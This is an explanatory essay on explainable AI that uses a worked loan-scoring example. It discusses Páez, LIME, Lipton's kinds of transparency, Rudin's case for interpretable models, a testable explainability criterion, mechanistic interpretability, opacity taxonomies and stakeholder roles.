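*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) argues that much of the demand for XAI comes from what its users can legitimately expect, so XAI needs a pragmatic theory, which defines an explanation as a good answer for a particular audience. The difficulty is keeping such a theory from becoming subjective and counting anything that satisfies the audience as an explanation.

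Páez tries to avoid this by making objective understanding the goal of XAI. He argues that XAI cannot provide explanations in the traditional sense, which philosophers of science usually require to be true. In his view, it is impossible in principle to trace a particular decision of a deep neural network to its true causes, even with full knowledge of the network's structure, weights and training data. Researchers who look for the internal mechanisms of such networks would dispute this.

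He argues that understanding is compatible with some falsehood. An underground railway map is easier for passengers to use because it misrepresents the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. The acceptable amount of distortion depends on the purpose, since the same map would be a poor guide for someone digging a new tunnel.

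For XAI, Páez recommends simpler models that approximate the original. Such a model must fit the original well enough, come with sufficient information about its limitations, and be comprehensible to its intended users. The false letter, "We only lend to people who earn £45,000 or more," fails the second condition. Every applicant can understand it, and it is accurate for anyone with exactly one missed payment, but it does not mention this restriction. The letter would be true if the lender added "with one missed payment on your record".

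Páez also distinguishes knowing why something happens from understanding why. Someone may know from the news that greenhouse gases are warming the planet without knowing how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures. Answering such what-if questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding a model's decision likewise requires some understanding of the model.

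By this standard, the applicant who has read only that an income of £45,000 would have been enough does not yet understand the refusal, because they cannot say whether clearing the missed payment would have been enough without a rise in income. Trying a few incomes in an online calculator would not meet Páez's standard either, because the applicant would be generalizing from a handful of cases without knowing how the model works. But an applicant who only wants to know what income to aim for does not need this much understanding. Langer and colleagues instead ask how much understanding a particular desideratum requires.

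### Whether approximations are only rationalizations

Critics of post-hoc methods object to tolerating false explanations. They say that methods like LIME produce rationalizations, plausible accounts of decisions that actually had other causes, and so give people a false sense of understanding. LIME's simple model performs a different calculation from the original model and sometimes produces a different output, so these critics infer that it probably cannot provide much understanding of the original.

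Defenders of these methods accept both facts. If the simple model always agreed with the neural network, the lender could use it instead. But the defenders reject the inference, because the same reasoning would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, falsely assumes that molecules do not interact. The law is quite inaccurate for some gases under some conditions, but students who learn it still understand gases better. Biologists have used a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. These false assumptions are deliberate, because they remove complications that would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing.

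Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations, and defenders of LIME argue that it works similarly. It reduces a complicated calculation to a few readable weights. A weight of zero indicates that the input made no important difference in cases like this one. LIME also covers small changes to the inputs, which are usually more useful to an applicant than large ones.

This defence rests on an account that defines the field's main terms by what stakeholders can understand. A model is interpretable, or transparent, to a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it well enough. It is explainable to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with a method whose output enables that person to understand why the model made its decision. A person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and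 can use that information.

The comparison with science works only if people know where an approximation stops being accurate. Suppose a lender uses a neural network that gives the same scores as the loan formula for incomes up to £60,000 but ignores any income above that. If LIME fits its simple model to cases near our applicant, it will produce the weights 0.1 and −1, which are correct for this applicant. For someone with an income of £70,000 and three missed payments, the same weights give 7 − 3 − 3.5 = 0.5, an approval, but the network gives 6 − 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, a refusal.

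Physicists know well when the gas law is accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom Páez quotes, complain that XAI researchers generally avoid working out when their own approximations are accurate. Even defenders of these approximations concede that LIME and SHAP often identify different inputs as the most important, and that attackers can manipulate some of these methods. The defenders' argument shows that an approximation can provide understanding, but not that any particular one does.

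### Understanding as a set of abilities

To test whether an explanation has produced understanding, researchers need to know what someone who understands can do. One proposal, which draws on philosophy, psychology and education research, defines understanding in XAI by six groups of abilities, each of which has a counterpart in the loan case.

| Ability | What it involves | A loan task |
|---|---|---|
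| Recognizing | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | Seeing −1.5 on the screen and knowing that it means a refusal |
| Assessing | Noticing when something is wrong or unreasonable | Realizing that a score of 2,995.5 must be an error, caused by entering the income in pounds instead of thousands |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | Working out that someone with £42,000 and one missed payment would be just below the threshold, at −0.3 |
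| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to achieve a goal | Finding a way to get approved, such as earning £35,000 and clearing the missed payment |
| Explaining | Giving causes or describing how the parts work together | Telling the applicant that their income alone put the score below 0 and the missed payment lowered it further |
| Designing | Specifying a whole system that meets set requirements | Developing a new scoring formula that stays within set limits for errors and unfairness |

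The abilities further down the table are usually harder to acquire, though intervening and explaining are on the same level. The order is not strict. For example, a developer with no lending experience may be able to explain exactly how a score came about but not notice that it is unreasonable. An explanation doesn't have to produce the hardest abilities if the stakeholder's desideratum requires less.

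An applicant who suspects discrimination must be able to assess whether their sex influenced the decision, and an auditor must be able to predict whether the system will continue to treat men and women alike. These abilities let them judge whether the system is fair, which is the epistemic facet. If the system is unfair, a developer who can intervene can provide the substantial facet by making it fair.

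One objection is that someone can understand a system without having these abilities, as a loan officer may understand a score but lack the words to explain it. Someone can also appear to have an ability without understanding anything, for instance by reciting an explanation from the bank's manual. If there are only two possible decisions, someone who tossed a coin would predict about half of them correctly. Supporters of the proposal reply that reciting and guessing don't count as explaining and predicting, and that researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or predict many new cases. They admit that passing such tests does not guarantee understanding in a deeper philosophical sense. This seems acceptable for XAI, because people's own reports are less reliable than the tests and can reflect only a feeling of understanding.

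### Krishnan's objection

If understanding matters because it helps to satisfy desiderata, it might be simpler to work on the desiderata directly. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarizes a paper in which the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues for this. She questions whether there is a black-box problem at all, and denies that AI should be required to be interpretable, explainable or transparent.

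Krishnan finds the terms unclear. Defining an interpretable system as one that people can understand does not help much, because the definition does not specify what understanding an algorithm means, or whether people should understand the output, the process inside the system, or the justification for the output.

She also points out that a causal explanation is not a justification. If you ask someone why they gave a particular answer, you do not want to hear which of their neurons fired. Similarly, our applicant could not learn from a record of a neural network's activity whether the refusal was reasonable. Even the loan formula has this problem, because seeing its weights does not show that they are justified.

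Her main argument is that interpretability is only a means to goals such as fairness and trustworthiness, and that there may be other ways to reach them. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender discriminates could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. If the scores differ because of biased training data, the developer could collect better data and retrain the model. The developer could also measure the model's accuracy on new cases. None of this requires understanding how the model works.

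The distinction between facets strengthens this argument. According to Langer and colleagues, explanations help mainly with the epistemic facet, which means knowing whether a system is fair. But an audit can also show this, and for some kinds of fairness it does so better than any explanation of the model. If the system is unfair, someone still has to fix it, whichever method revealed the problem.

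Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem only insofar as it undermines particular purposes, such as making sure that models work beyond the data they were developed on and improving the decisions clinicians make with them. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions than seeing how the algorithm works.

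Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

### Replies to Krishnan

The abilities partly address the complaint about unclear terms because they can be tested. A lender can test, for example, the requirement that applicants be able to find a way to get approved. The same ability can also serve several desiderata, as when being able to assess a score helps a loan officer decide whether to trust it and helps an applicant contest it. Understanding is therefore a useful concept for designers even if nobody wants it for its own sake.

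Krishnan is right that causes are not justifications, but the lender still has to know what influenced a decision to justify it honestly. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that their income made repayment too unlikely, when the model had relied on their postcode. Income might have been a good reason to refuse the loan, but it was not the reason for this refusal. Muralidharan and Savulescu's proposal also requires understanding, but of why the decision is correct rather than how the algorithm works.

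Another reply is that explanations can make audits more effective. In *XAudit*, Yadav and Moshkovitz (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature. The owner keeps the model secret but answers the auditor's queries with decisions and explanations. Yadav and Moshkovitz conclude that counterfactual explanations are extremely helpful.

A formula like the lender's, which only adds and subtracts weighted inputs, shows why. If every input can vary freely, the approved case closest to a refused one in straight-line distance differs from it in every input that has a weight, so one such counterfactual would show whether the lender was taking age into account. The sentence about £45,000 changes only the income, so it would not show this. The auditor must also be able to trust the answers, and Yadav and Moshkovitz discuss what to do if the owner is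 untruthful.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that explanations can help people check a model's work faster. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) measured how efficiently people gave correct labels in two tasks, one with books and one with film reviews, when they could see explanations of a model's predictions. The best results with explanations were 19 per cent higher than without them in the book task and more than twice as high in the film task. However, labelling texts is much simpler than auditing a lender for discrimination.

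Applicants cannot replace an auditor by comparing their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that people without access to the model, including groups of users, can never guarantee that it deserves their trust. They need more data to check the explanations when each one covers a smaller range of cases. When stakeholders want to know that the whole system is sound, this result favours audits by someone with access to the model over explanations for individuals.

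Páez argues that reliability is not enough, because a model may have learned patterns that hold in past data but not in future data. For example, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and LIME revealed the mistake. An explanation can suggest what to test. Krishnan could reply that testing the classifier on pictures of wolves without snow would also have revealed the mistake, but somebody would first have had to suspect the snow. Páez adds that after a harmful decision, knowing only how accurate the model used to be is not enough to establish who is to blame.

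### Which desiderata still require understanding

The objection succeeds for some desiderata and fails for others. The table applies it to the main kinds on Langer and colleagues' list.

| Desideratum | How to pursue it without explaining the model | What still requires understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness | Tests on new and deliberately difficult cases | Finding out why the model failed |
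| Fairness between groups | Audits of decisions, better training data | Tracing a difference to its source |
| Privacy, security | Collecting less data, restricting access | Very little about how the model decides |
| Appropriate trust | Published error rates, an accurate confidence level for each score | Noticing that a case is unlike those the model was tested on |
| Accountability | Records of decisions, clear responsibilities | Establishing what caused a harmful decision |
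| Autonomy, informed consent, education, scientific insight | No complete substitute | Part of the desideratum itself |

The objection most clearly fails for the desiderata in the last row. People cannot give informed consent to something they know nothing about, and scientists who want to learn from a model gain no insight from hearing that it is accurate. This does not settle how much understanding these desiderata require. Someone who consents to a credit check may need to know which data the lender uses and what depends on the result, but not how much each missed payment counts.

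An opaque system can still support some trust and accountability. A reliable but opaque program's diagnosis may give a doctor good reason to believe that a patient has cancer. But whether to give the patient chemotherapy also depends on what the patient wants and what risks they will accept. Some writers on medical AI therefore argue that a less accurate system may sometimes lead to better results for patients if doctors can interpret it more easily. Tests of the model alone cannot show whether it does, because the results depend on how doctors and patients use the system.

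Fairness can be judged across all of a lender's decisions or in a single case. An audit can show a regulator that the lender treats men and women alike on average, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal also needs to know what counted against them. For example, the lender may have recorded someone else's missed payment under their name, an error that an audit of thousands of decisions could easily overlook. An applicant who wants to try again needs to know of a change they can actually make that would be enough for approval.

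## Explainability as a property of the model itself

Whether a lender can name such a change depends partly on its model. With the loan formula, anyone can work out every combination of income and missed payments that leads to approval. With a large neural network, the lender has to search through altered applications and may overlook the one that would suit the applicant best. Because this difference doesn't depend on who the applicant is, some researchers regard explainability as a property of models. In their view, a model's structure determines whether anyone can explain it truthfully, and the audience only affects how to present the explanation.

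The loan case gives this view some support. Anyone with the formula and the applicants' data can check the attribution, the sentence about £45,000 and the note about points. If nobody can read the model, nobody can check a letter this way, and a letter that satisfies every applicant may still be false. Training can help an applicant who cannot read formulas, but not when nobody has managed to read the model. The view is also practical because a regulator could test a model once instead of once for every audience.

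### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, examined the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the loan formula does. Lipton found that the claim is true for only some meanings of "interpretable", and he distinguished three ways a model can be transparent.

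A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation in a reasonable time, using the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned). It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure instead of the finished model. One can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on new data, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

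Suppose the lender extends its formula from two inputs to 1,000, each with its own weight. Every weight still has a plain meaning. An extra £1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score, whatever the other 999 inputs are, so the formula is as decomposable as before. But scoring one applicant now takes about 2,000 multiplications and additions, or nearly three hours at five seconds each. Nobody could do that in their head, so the formula is no longer simulatable, although it has the same form.

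Simulatability therefore depends on the reader. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that because human cognition is limited, this vagueness spans only several orders of magnitude, so some models are too big for anyone to simulate. Decomposability is much closer to a property of the model, since a weight of 0.1 has the same effect whoever reads it. It still depends partly on the reader, because the inputs must also be meaningful. Most applicants know what a missed payment is, fewer know what a debt ratio is, and an input that a program built by combining dozens of others may mean nothing to anyone.

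| Lending model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 1,000 familiar inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 1,000 inputs built by a program | No | No | Yes |
| Large neural network, familiar inputs | No | The inputs are, the parameters are not | No |

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a tree can be simulatable in one sense but not in another. A full tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has more than a million endpoints, so nobody could take in the whole tree, but anyone could follow a single applicant through the 20 questions.

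Even a readable weight can mislead people about the world. In Lipton's example, a model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its inputs also identify older people, infants and people with weak immune systems. The weight would correctly describe the model's calculation in both cases, but it would not show whether vaccination protects people.

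### Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin advises using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. The core of her 2019 argument, which Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, is that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. A post-hoc explanation therefore has to differ from the model somewhere.

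An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem because it is its own explanation. Rudin also objects that post-hoc explanations often contain too little. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) retells her example of a method that had to explain why a network might label a picture of a dog "husky", and then why it might label the same picture "flute". The two explanations were almost identical. They may have correctly shown which parts of the picture mattered, but they did not show how those parts could support one label and not the other.

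The benefit of a readable model is clearest when the model has learned something dangerous. Lipton describes a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. In a readable model, a doctor can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and question it, while in a large network the same pattern could easily go unnoticed.

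Rudin's argument shows that an approximation must be wrong in some cases, but not that it is wrong for the person who receives the explanation. The weights LIME found in the earlier example were correct for our applicant but wrong for someone earning £70,000. Her argument is stronger as a claim about checking, because without a readable model neither applicant can easily find out whether their own explanation is wrong.

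A simple type of model is not always readable, however. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to predict as well as deep networks do, and the models are then no longer decomposable. He also warns against giving up accuracy too readily, because patients may be better off with a model that makes fewer mistakes, even if doctors are quicker to trust a transparent one.

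Lenders already use such models for credit scoring. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The inputs include the debt ratio and the number of late payments. But borrowers who know this can improve their score by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, which lowers their debt ratio without making them more likely to repay.

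### A testable criterion

If Lipton is right that no type of model is automatically interpretable, the property view needs a test for individual models. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose one in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. They object that researchers mostly recognize inherently explainable models by intuition, which doesn't help a regulator who has to audit those models.

Merry and colleagues start from a definition surprisingly close to the relational ones. They say an explanation represents a model in some language and serves a purpose for an audience. The model is explainable if there is an explanation that is accurate, that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose. They explicitly require accuracy, whereas Bohlender and Köhl rely on the word "understand" to exclude false explanations.

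The test itself works on the model's structure. It represents the model as a computational graph, a diagram in which each node is an input, a calculation or an output, and arrows show which results feed into which calculations. Whoever wants to show that the model is explainable divides the graph into sections and writes an annotation for each:

A = (S, H, Ξ)

S is the section, H is a hypothesis about what the section does, and Ξ is the evidence for that hypothesis. Separating H from Ξ lets one explanation serve different people. A patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce stage fright by slowing a racing heart, while a pharmacologist can check the trials that support it.

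The evidence can be a mathematical proof. Suppose a section calculates β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ greater than 0, and the hypothesis is that risk is lowest at age 50 and rises on either side. The slope is 2β₁(age − 50), which is negative before 50, zero at 50 and positive after it, so the hypothesis must be true. If a section is too complicated for such a proof, researchers can remove or alter it and observe how the output changes. This evidence is weaker, because the section might still behave differently on an unusual input.

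Explaining a model requires explaining how its parts combine, as well as the parts themselves. For example, someone may know how a model calculates one risk from age and another from blood pressure, but not whether it adds or multiplies the two risks. Merry and colleagues therefore also require annotations that explain the combinations. A model is inherently explainable if valid annotations cover every node (structural coverage) and every combination (compositional coverage), and the topmost annotation covers the whole path from the inputs to the output.

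The loan formula passes easily. One annotation states that each £1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score, and another that each missed payment takes off 1. The weights are the evidence for both. A third states that the model adds the two contributions and subtracts 3.5. These annotations do not justify the weights, and Merry and colleagues acknowledge that an inherently explainable model can be wrong about the world. They also distinguish a model that is explainable from one that somebody has explained.

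They applied the test to four types of model in outline and to one working medical model in full.

| Model | Annotations | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with few inputs | One per input, and one stating that the contributions add up | Explainable |
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | One per input, but a useful account of the whole only if the inputs form meaningful groups | Probably not explainable in practice |
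| Decision tree | One per path through the questions, and one stating that exactly one path applies to each case | Explainable |
| Small neural network with every node connected to all nodes in the next layer | No obvious sections to annotate | Not explainable |
| PREDICT, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke | 12 for the inputs, 4 for groups of inputs, 1 for the whole | Explainable, and explained |

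In the second row, the annotation "all contributions add up" is true of a linear model with 10,000 inputs and meets the formal requirements, but Merry and colleagues call it vacuous because it would not help anyone understand a prediction. The structural part of the test does not exclude it. Only the initial definition does, by requiring an explanation that an audience can understand and use. The same problem arises with the loan formula with 1,000 inputs. It would pass if the lender could sort the inputs into meaningful groups, such as earnings, debts and repayment history, but whether a group is meaningful depends partly on the reader.

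Merry and colleagues' conclusion about neural networks is also less certain than it looks. Their example has 4 inputs, two layers of 16 nodes and 1 output, which makes 336 connections and 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible sets of connections. They argue that nobody could search all of these for sections with a meaning of their own. But researchers need not check every set if the network's behaviour suggests where to look. Merry and colleagues also present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a network that nobody has annotated may still be explainable. They are more hopeful about sparse networks, in which each node has few connections and natural sections are easier to find.

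The most substantial case is PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk from 12 inputs, some of which interact. One annotation states that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8 per cent, based on the model's weight for age, which gives 7.8 per cent for women and 7.0 per cent for men. Another states that diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at 70. A third warns that patients on blood pressure medication have a higher predicted risk because doctors prescribe it to people already at risk, not because the medication harms them.

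Merry and colleagues produced the first draft with an AI tool and then checked it by hand, but at least one mistake remains. The annotation on smoking puts the added risk for former smokers at 15 to 25 per cent, but the evidence given with it puts the figure at 9 per cent for women and 8 per cent for men. Under the criterion, this annotation is invalid until somebody corrects it. The mistake is easy to fix, and a reader can find it because the claim appears next to its evidence. But it also shows that complete coverage does not guarantee that an explanation is correct when only the people who wrote it have checked it.

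The paper explains the model to academics who know predictive models and does not test whether doctors or patients could follow the explanation. It shows that the model's structure permits a complete explanation for one expert audience.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to do for large neural networks what these annotations do for PREDICT. They look for the internal components and causal steps that produce a network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the most active research programme that treats explanations as something to find in the model.

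Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most other XAI research follows a "divide-and-conquer strategy". Researchers develop many methods, identify situations in which people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. Kästner and Crook accept that this often works. LIME can help people judge which of two models is better, and counterfactuals can show applicants what to change. But Kästner and Crook argue that such results, however many are combined, don't explain how the system works as a whole, which people need to understand to predict what it will do in new situations.

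They illustrate this with CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanies a picture on the internet. Researchers made it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. A method that highlights important parts of a picture would have pointed to the label, but would not have explained why the model relied on it instead of the fruit. When researchers examined the network, they found neurons (small calculating units) that respond to both images and written text. This made it easy to explain the mistake and to predict what CLIP would do with other labels.

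The same approach would help with the imaginary lending network that ignores income above £60,000. LIME's weights for our applicant do not show this limit. A researcher who found the component that passes on income only up to £60,000 could predict that the network would refuse the applicant with £70,000 and three missed payments, without testing such a case.

Almost anyone can understand the CLIP finding that some neurons respond to both a thing and its written name, but checking it requires access to the network and experience with such experiments. The finding also covers only one feature of CLIP, whereas Kästner and Crook aim for what they call a holistic explanation, typically diagrams with text that describe the network's entire functional structure. They do not count every global method as holistic. A chart of how the average output changes with one input, for example, describes the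 whole model's behaviour but not the parts that produce it.

To get there, they recommend the strategies that biologists use on organisms: looking for patterns, dividing the system by function, locating each function, and intervening to see what changes. They admit that this takes much more time and labour than running an existing method. A lender could easily spare that time and labour for a small model, but perhaps not for a large one that it retrains every month.

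Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the philosophical basis for looking inside. They argue that a network that has learned general patterns already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the form of the calculations it performs on what it has learned to represent. Researchers do not make up this explanation but extract it. They set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

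- **Model-level:** it explains the neural network, not the larger software system around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** tests could show that it is wrong.

LIME's weights fail the second condition, because they belong to a simple model that exists only outside the network.

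The conditions also give faithfulness a stricter meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the model's at each layer. Suppose a lender's program calculates 0.1 × (income − 10 × missed payments − 35), with income in thousands of pounds. For our applicant this gives 0.1 × (30 − 10 − 35) = −1.5, the same result as the loan formula, and the two agree for every other applicant too. But the program first subtracts £10,000 from the applicant's income for each missed payment, a step the loan formula doesn't contain. An explanation that includes this step is behaviourally faithful to both but explanatorily faithful only to the lender's program.

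The same strictness applies to claims about what a network represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt criteria from an earlier philosophical account and set three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent, for example, missed payments. The pattern must carry information about missed payments. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the predictions worse. And it must be possible to cause the network to make an error, for instance by copying the pattern from an applicant with missed payments into the processing of one with a clean record.

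Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the *best* explanation depends on the interpreter's initial concepts and expectations, and on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Even methods that seem to take explanations directly from the network involve assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a network's activity into separate features on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition.

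Part of the property view survives this concession, because whether an explanation matches the steps a network performs does not depend on who asks. Which matching explanation is best does depend on who asks. The existence of such steps also does not guarantee that people can understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand the methods learned by networks that generalize well, and they say that the whole project would be intractable without it.

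Their first condition also limits what such explanations can achieve, because people deal with whole systems and the model is only one part. Even a perfect explanation of a lender's neural network would not show that the surrounding software had given it a record of someone else's missed payment.

### What makes a model opaque

The property view usually assumes that some models are transparent and others opaque. Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object that most XAI researchers never define opacity. These researchers instead take linear models, decision trees and rules as examples of transparency and call a system opaque if it differs from them.

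Facchini and Termine describe two cases in which this ranking fails. Neuroscientists who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks also show how something built like a brain could perform visual tasks. A molecular biologist who wants to know how genetic mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, since neither reveals the biological mechanism. Facchini and Termine suspect that the usual ranking reflects the interests of computer scientists, who mostly want to understand and check how programs work internally.

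They instead distinguish kinds of opacity, two of which matter for the loan. Access opacity means that people cannot get at the elements they need to explain, predict and control the system. It can affect the training data, the training procedure or the finished model, and can come from secrecy, lack of knowledge or the system's complexity. Link opacity means that a model used to study a phenomenon does not provide enough information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind that phenomenon. The published loan formula has almost no access opacity for anyone who can read it. But an economist who wants to know why people with missed payments default more often would learn nothing from the weight of −1, so the formula has link opacity for this purpose.

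A defender of the property view can reply that both counterexamples concern the link between a model and the world. The neuroscientist does not claim to follow a deep network's calculations more easily than a list of rules. For access opacity, Facchini and Termine list three causes, one of which is complexity, which they describe as the number and type of a system's elements and the relations between them. Complexity in this sense is a property of the system's structure, even if its effects depend on the reader's abilities.

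The reply works only for a modest version of the view, that a model's structure makes it harder to follow. Calling the model opaque still requires saying for whom and for what purpose. Kästner and Crook accept this, although they want researchers to look inside the model. They define opacity as an agent's lack of knowledge about whatever elements matter for that agent's goals, so the same system can be opaque to a user but not to its developer.

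A lender might also have to remedy causes of opacity other than complexity. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes eight sources of opacity, grouped as architectural, analytical and socio-technical, and argues that no single strategy for achieving transparency is always best. For example, making a model readable helps little if the lender keeps it secret.

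### Whether XAI provides explanations at all

Páez argues that what XAI researchers call explanation has little in common with scientific explanation, and that they should speak of "understandable AI" instead. He is responding to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued in 2021 that complexity never makes anything unexplainable and that four established philosophical accounts of explanation apply to deep networks as they do to natural phenomena.

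The oldest of these accounts is Carl Hempel's, in which explaining an event means deducing it from true statements of general laws and particular circumstances. Erasmus and colleagues propose to treat a full list of the network's weights and connections as the laws and the input as the circumstances, so that the output can be deduced from them. Páez replies that a list of weights describes one particular object, so it lacks the generality of a law. He adds that nobody can relate the weights of an opaque network to the features of the input, and that nobody can verify the weights, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well.

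Hempel's second account replaces strict laws with statistical ones. Páez argues that applying it to a network shows only that the network is usually right, which does not explain how it reached any particular output. The other two accounts explain events by physical processes and mechanisms. Páez objects that a network is a mathematical object, so talk of signals passing between its neurons is only an analogy. The computer's circuits are physical, but nobody could connect events in them with the steps of the calculation.

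Páez's claim that nobody can verify the weights conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who stress that researchers know every weight exactly and can change any of them. Páez is right that more than one set of weights often fits the training data, but the lender can read the weights from a stored file instead of inferring them from the data. His claim holds for outsiders who can only submit applications and see the results.

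The argument about laws also applies to the loan formula, which describes one particular object. By this standard, nobody could scientifically explain our applicant's refusal either, although anyone can calculate it. If so, Hempel's account does not separate readable models from unreadable ones. As for causes, Páez himself says that an account based on counterfactuals, such as James Woodward's, would suit machine learning better. On such an account, one explains an output by showing what would have changed it. Researchers gather this kind of evidence when they alter part of a network and observe the result.

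His remaining objection is that people cannot make sense of a large network's weights. This is still true of most weights, but it reflects only what researchers have found so far, and the discovery about CLIP shows that they can sometimes make sense of part of a network.

### The call to move beyond XAI

In 2026, Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers from universities and technology companies, called for the field to change direction. They criticize post-hoc explanations of complex models, especially those meant to win users' trust, but explicitly exclude inherently interpretable models from this criticism. Much of their argument therefore supports Rudin. For example, they cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations it provided did not help the clinicians recognize the bias.

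They also claim to have found two paradoxes in XAI. According to one, deep explanations are faithful but too complicated for users, while superficial ones are understandable but inaccurate, so no explanation can be both true and useful. If this were right, it would also be a problem for mechanistic interpretability, since a complete account of a large network could be as hard to understand as the network itself.

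But the argument equates leaving something out with getting something wrong. "A missed payment lowers your score by one point" leaves out most of the loan formula, yet it is true, and an applicant can use it. Merry and colleagues' separation of hypothesis and evidence also depends on a statement being able to be incomplete and still true. The difficulty is finding statements about a large network that are both simple and true, and the paradox doesn't show that none exist.

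The other paradox extends Rudin's argument. Suppose a simple model M₂ explains a black box M₁. If M₂ is complete and faithful, people can understand M₁ through it, so M₁ is no longer a black box. If M₂ is not, its relation to M₁ is opaque, and explaining that relation requires a third model, M₃. The same two possibilities apply to M₃, so either XAI eventually makes itself unnecessary or the series of models never ends.

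The first half shows at most that a perfect explanation would have succeeded. The second half assumes that only another model could explain how M₂ differs from M₁. A lender could instead state that LIME's weights are reliable only for incomes up to £60,000, just as a map can carry a note on its accuracy without a second map. Rudin's simpler version, that approximations fail somewhere and users often cannot tell where, does not depend on either assumption.

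Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to verify and certify what AI systems do, as an alternative to explaining black boxes to users. They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials have shown that it is effective. They also propose work on how AI can produce valid knowledge, systems adapted to particular communities of users, and continued technical research on how models work internally.

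The comparison with drug trials suits some AI systems better than others. In a trial, researchers can observe outcomes for patients who take the drug and for those who do not. A lender sees whether the people it approves repay, but never learns whether the people it refused would have. Experts would therefore have much less to verify about refusals, and reading the model may be one of the few ways to notice its errors.

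## Which groups need explanations, and whether their needs differ

Even when experts can read a lender's model, the lender has to decide what to tell everyone else. It cannot write a separate explanation for each of a million customers, so it sorts people into groups and tries to give each group a suitable one. The usual groups are developers, deployers, users, affected people and regulators. Researchers have proposed several other classifications, and they disagree about whether to sort people by role, motive or knowledge.

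### Classifications by role and by motive

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort people by their role in relation to a machine-learning system. Creators build or own it. Operators enter data and receive the output, and executors make decisions based on that output. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the model. Examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can have several roles. Someone who uses a route planner to drive to work is its operator, executor and decision-subject.

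In one of their scenarios, a loan application, Tomsett and colleagues count the employee who deals with the customer as only an operator, because senior staff have already decided what each score leads to and the employee just passes on the result. The senior staff are the executors. Our loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score of −1.5, so this officer would be an executor too. The same job can therefore fall under different roles at two banks with different lending policies. Tomsett and colleagues also disagreed among themselves about a medical scenario, in which either the doctor or the patient could count as the decision-maker.

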